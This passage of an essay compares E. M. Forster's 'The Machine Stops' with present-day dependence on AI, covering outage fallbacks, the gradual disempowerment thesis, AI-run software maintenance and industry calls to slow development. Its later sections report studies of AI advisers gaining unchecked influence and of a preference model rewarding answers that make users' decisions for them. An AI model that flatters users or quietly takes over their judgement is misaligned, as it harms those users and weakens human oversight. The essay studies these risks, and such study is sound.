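None of the groups studied fits the hypothetical pattern of a large gain with the tool and a loss without it. The Polish doctors showed only a loss, while the less experienced Norwegians did better with the tool and no worse without it. The pupils with GPT Base come closest, but their practice answers were useful only for learning, so averaging their practice and exam results would make little sense.

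The average also misleads when a single failure can be fatal. Suppose a whole community works like the invented worker and needs at least 90 units a day to survive. It was safe before the tool, when it produced 100, but now its output would fall to 80 in any long failure. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that lasts the whole year, average output is still about 129.5, but the community has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a failure for a century. A fallback that kept output at 90 during a failure would add only 0.1 to the average, yet it would save everyone. Someone who judged fallbacks by average output would probably cut this one as a waste of money, much as Forster's people gave up their respirators without much regret.

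The calculation matters where an AI failure could kill people or stop something everybody needs. In those cases, the lowest output people can survive on is a better guide than the average. Most uses of AI are not like this. If a programmer's AI assistant fails for a day, for example, the work is late.

### Two real interruptions

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but it caused the disruption that Skidelsky's letter describes. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but by then many of the computers could not start up to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the faulty file by hand.

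Simple fallbacks worked well in some places. Many doctors' surgeries in England lost the system that holds appointments and patient records, and NHS England said they could use paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Some airports wrote out boarding passes by hand. Paper was less help to Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because the software that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the changes. Rescheduling thousands of crew members by hand is too big a job. These cases show that a fallback has to suit the amount of work as well as the kind. They don't show whether staff had become worse at manual work, and the system that failed was not an AI.

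The second interruption did involve AI. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of how the government now licenses AI models. There seems to be no published account of how this affected users or which fallbacks they tried. Nineteen days would have been long enough to see whether programmers slowed down, made more mistakes or managed well.

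Nineteen days is about 5 per cent of a year, so even the invented worker, with no other tool, would have averaged about 127 over the year. Real users probably did better, since the order covered only two models and they could switch to an older one or a competitor's. Switching protects people against the loss of one supplier, but it would not help if a power cut or network failure stopped all suppliers at once, and it gives nobody practice in working without AI.

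## Does the story describe how people could gradually lose control to AI?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence to AI without any revolt by the machines, and even if every AI did exactly what its operators asked. Shops could stay full and the lights could stay on while this happened. Because the systems would keep working, people would not find out how well they manage without them, as they do when an outage or a government order takes a system away.

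### Being needed

The argument begins with the observation that large social systems give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People keep the systems that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems cannot run without them. Workers can leave a firm, and taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can refuse to cooperate with a state. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

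Next, AI could do the work instead of people, beginning with paid jobs. Many economists would object that there is always more useful work to do, and that people will have something worth selling even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepted the principle on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, but replied that employing someone costs more than their wage. Firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, he said, and the law forbids it anyway. He expects that employers will eventually see adults in much the same way, as slow and unreliable compared with machines, and that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would then look irresponsible.

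States would also need people less. Duvenaud argues that Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries mainly because free, educated people made their countries richer and stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and had an automated army would have less reason to share power. His history is simplified, since states also support many people who are too old or ill to work. But those people have relatives and fellow voters who do work, and the thesis concerns a time when hardly anyone does.

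Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed living people to carry them. Ideas that ruin their followers therefore tend to die out. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected both violence and sex and did not last. If AI systems produce culture and pass it to one another, this check on harmful ideas weakens. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a culture made mostly by and for AI systems, which people could neither understand nor benefit from.

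Two further steps make the loss worse. Some incentives already reward things that are bad for people, such as clickbait, and AI could follow those incentives more effectively than people do. Losses in one system also spread to the others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on influencing the law, and the new law can make it easier to replace more workers. In the end people might be unable to command resources, affect important decisions, or perhaps even secure their own survival.

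This argument is probably weakest on property. If people own the AI systems, the profits should go to people. When Wiblin raised this, Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. But he admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" to rule out people collecting a small rent forever. In an economy thousands of times larger than today's, a small rent could pay for a very comfortable life. He expects such a period, and thinks the danger would come later, when people and machines had to compete for land or power. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80 per cent. That figure covers sudden takeovers by AI as well as the gradual route.

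### What the paper and the story have in common

The paper does not mention or cite Forster. The comparison comes from readers of the story, and Xing comes closest to making it, though without naming the paper. AI researchers usually ask whether an AI will let people correct it, but Xing asks whether people will still be able to. The Machine never resists being switched off, but switching it off would kill everyone who lives inside it. Xing writes that a system has already escaped human control if it becomes indispensable before it becomes trustworthy.

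In both Forster's story and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could end or disempower civilisation, nobody plans the outcome, and each step looks like an improvement. Forster's narrator says it is "convenient to give the name of progress" to a succession of irresistible pressures. In theory the Machine is still humanity's tool, but in practice almost everyone worships it. The 2026 analysis describes a similar gap, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. It adds that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, because people routinely delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules.

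Forster never says where the pressure on the Central Committee comes from, but Kulveit and colleagues attribute such pressure to competition. A firm or government that insists on human workers and judgement falls behind one that does not, so even people who dislike the trend have reason to go along with it.

### "If it could work without us"

Kuno says something close to the paper's thesis when he tells his mother about the hills of Wessex. He says that the Machine develops, but "not on our lines", that people exist only as the blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, notes that Forster acknowledged the influence of Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had imagined machines evolving and people coming to depend on them.

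Commentators on AI tend to quote an earlier part of the speech. Solove opens his essay with Kuno's complaint that people made the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so. The survey respondent at Imagining the Digital Future quotes the same sentence but stops before Kuno compares people to blood corpuscles, the part of the speech that bears most directly on gradual disempowerment.

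However, Kuno is describing a Machine that could do without people, unlike the one he lives in. His Machine needs workers who understand it, and it breaks down because none are left. The gradual disempowerment thesis concerns systems that would keep running properly after people had stopped understanding them.

The plot gives little support to Kuno's suspicion. Vashti's lectures on Australian music do nothing to keep the Machine going, but it feeds and doctors her until it fails. It also maintains the population. Most of the passengers on her air-ship are young men from the public nurseries on their way to fill the rooms of the dead, and one man is returning from Sumatra, where he had been sent to father children. Food and air eventually run short because the Machine is in disrepair, not because anyone has decided, as the thesis would lead a reader to expect, that Vashti is a waste of resources.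 Perhaps no one decides this because the Machine has no competitor for those resources. The killing of strong infants is a closer parallel, because the authorities are selecting people to suit the system.

The two dangers call for different precautions. Spare power stations and trained engineers would have saved Forster's civilisation, but they would not help people whose machines worked well but no longer served them. Those people would need some power over the machines' owners and rulers, such as votes that counted or property that the courts protected. The dangers can also reinforce each other, because a society cannot credibly threaten to shut down a system it needs to survive. A practical fallback may therefore be worth having for political reasons even if the system never fails.

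### Can AI repair itself?

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* treats the Mending Apparatus as an early image of a machine that maintains itself. The Machine can do this only up to a point, because nothing repairs the Mending Apparatus. How closely AI resembles such a machine is now partly a factual question.

In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that public models could succeed about half the time on some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It found that the length of task they could manage was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

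AI can also check software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A computer can verify every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. This is an advantage over Forster's committees, which judge complaints about their own work. But a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. For example, one of the proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't show whether the programs do anything useful.

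Repair still lags behind the discovery of faults. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found vulnerabilities, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. All of this also concerns code, and an AI that can patch a program cannot necessarily replace a burnt-out transformer at a power station. The models themselves run on chips and electricity that people still largely supply.

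For software, then, Forster's kind of breakdown looks less likely than it did a year or two ago. That is only partly reassuring, because AI that can maintain itself is also closer to the machine Kuno feared. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A serious failure that AI could not repair would interrupt that progress. It might do great harm, but it would also make people necessary again, provided that enough of them still knew what to do. The programmers who learned less with a chatbot had their largest losses in finding errors, a skill that such a repair would require.

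### Many machines instead of one

Forster's civilisation has only one Machine. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to build the strongest models, and Chinese developers, some months behind, release models that anyone can download. This makes a worldwide stoppage less likely.

According to the paper, though, competition drives people to give up control. Forster's Central Committee could have kept respirators or trained more engineers without falling behind a competitor. But a company that keeps people in charge of decisions its competitors automate may lose customers, and a government that does the same may worry about its enemies. Duvenaud thinks states that let people take a meaningful part could end up at a disadvantage. So a world of competing systems is less vulnerable to breakdown than Forster's, but possibly more vulnerable to gradual disempowerment. How much more depends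 on how far AI alone outperforms people working with AI, which will differ greatly between, say, writing code and running a primary school.

### A danger that people admit

No one in the story admits that the Machine is out of hand. In 2026, however, many people who build AI have said publicly that its development may be going too fast. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

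In November Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Executives do have commercial reasons to favour some rules over others, but that charge is harder to make against the employees who signed the July letter, or against the public. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

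This is a large difference from the story. Open discussion makes it possible to act early, but it does not ensure that anyone will. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay has a limited effect while its own smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue. The estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but it suggests how little a warning may achieve if the people who agree with it cannot act together.

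### Could AI itself warn people?

The main objection to the thesis is that AI which follows its users' intentions would help them avoid losing control. It could tell a voter that a new law would weaken her rights, or explain to a government how to get out of an arms race. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a version of this argument. By contrast, neither Forster's Machine nor its Book ever advises anyone to depend less on the Machine.

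Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is the biggest reason for hope, but he gave two reasons why it might not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as he thinks happened before the First World War. Governments and companies may also refuse to let ordinary people have AI that is truly on their side. For example, a state might reasonably stop AI from helping anyone build a bomb, and then also stop it from organising an effective protest.

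In written replies to critics, Duvenaud conceded that the paper had not directly addressed Greenblatt's objection, and said he was unsure of his answer. He thinks it depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement that people could not. Or they might race to make binding threats, and the weaker ones might reject any deal for fear of losing their power later.

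He also compares humanity to monkeys living in a forest beside a city, with loyal human representatives to speak for them. The representatives can see that developers want the land. But they produce less wealth than people who have no monkeys to look after, so they gradually lose influence, and the monkeys lose the forest. The comparison assumes much of its conclusion, because it takes for granted that loyalty to the monkeys is expensive. Duvenaud says elsewhere in his replies that the main question is the cost of coordination, and that people might be fine if it is low.

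Advice may also carry its own risk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only talk. The AI gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A safety check before release might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but miss the influence that builds up over months. This result is theoretical, and people may have good reason to stop checking an adviser that keeps being right. Still, it weakens the objection, because people who no longer question their AI could not tell whether its warnings or reassurances were sound.

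*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how people treat AI advice now. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using privacy-protecting software. Two of the researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. It called this situational disempowerment. The term excludes most loss of skill, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

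Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, which Sharma and colleagues treat as raising the risk. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even a rate of, say, one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases in every 100 million conversations.

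The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. It also barely covers the economy or the state directly. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link, since people are likely to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, even though their work no longer reflects what their human members value, institutions could drift away from those values before AI replaces anyone.

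In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, which its developers had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. An AI trained on this kind of approval could learn to make people's decisions for them because they like it, and would be less likely to give them an unwelcome warning about relying on it too much.
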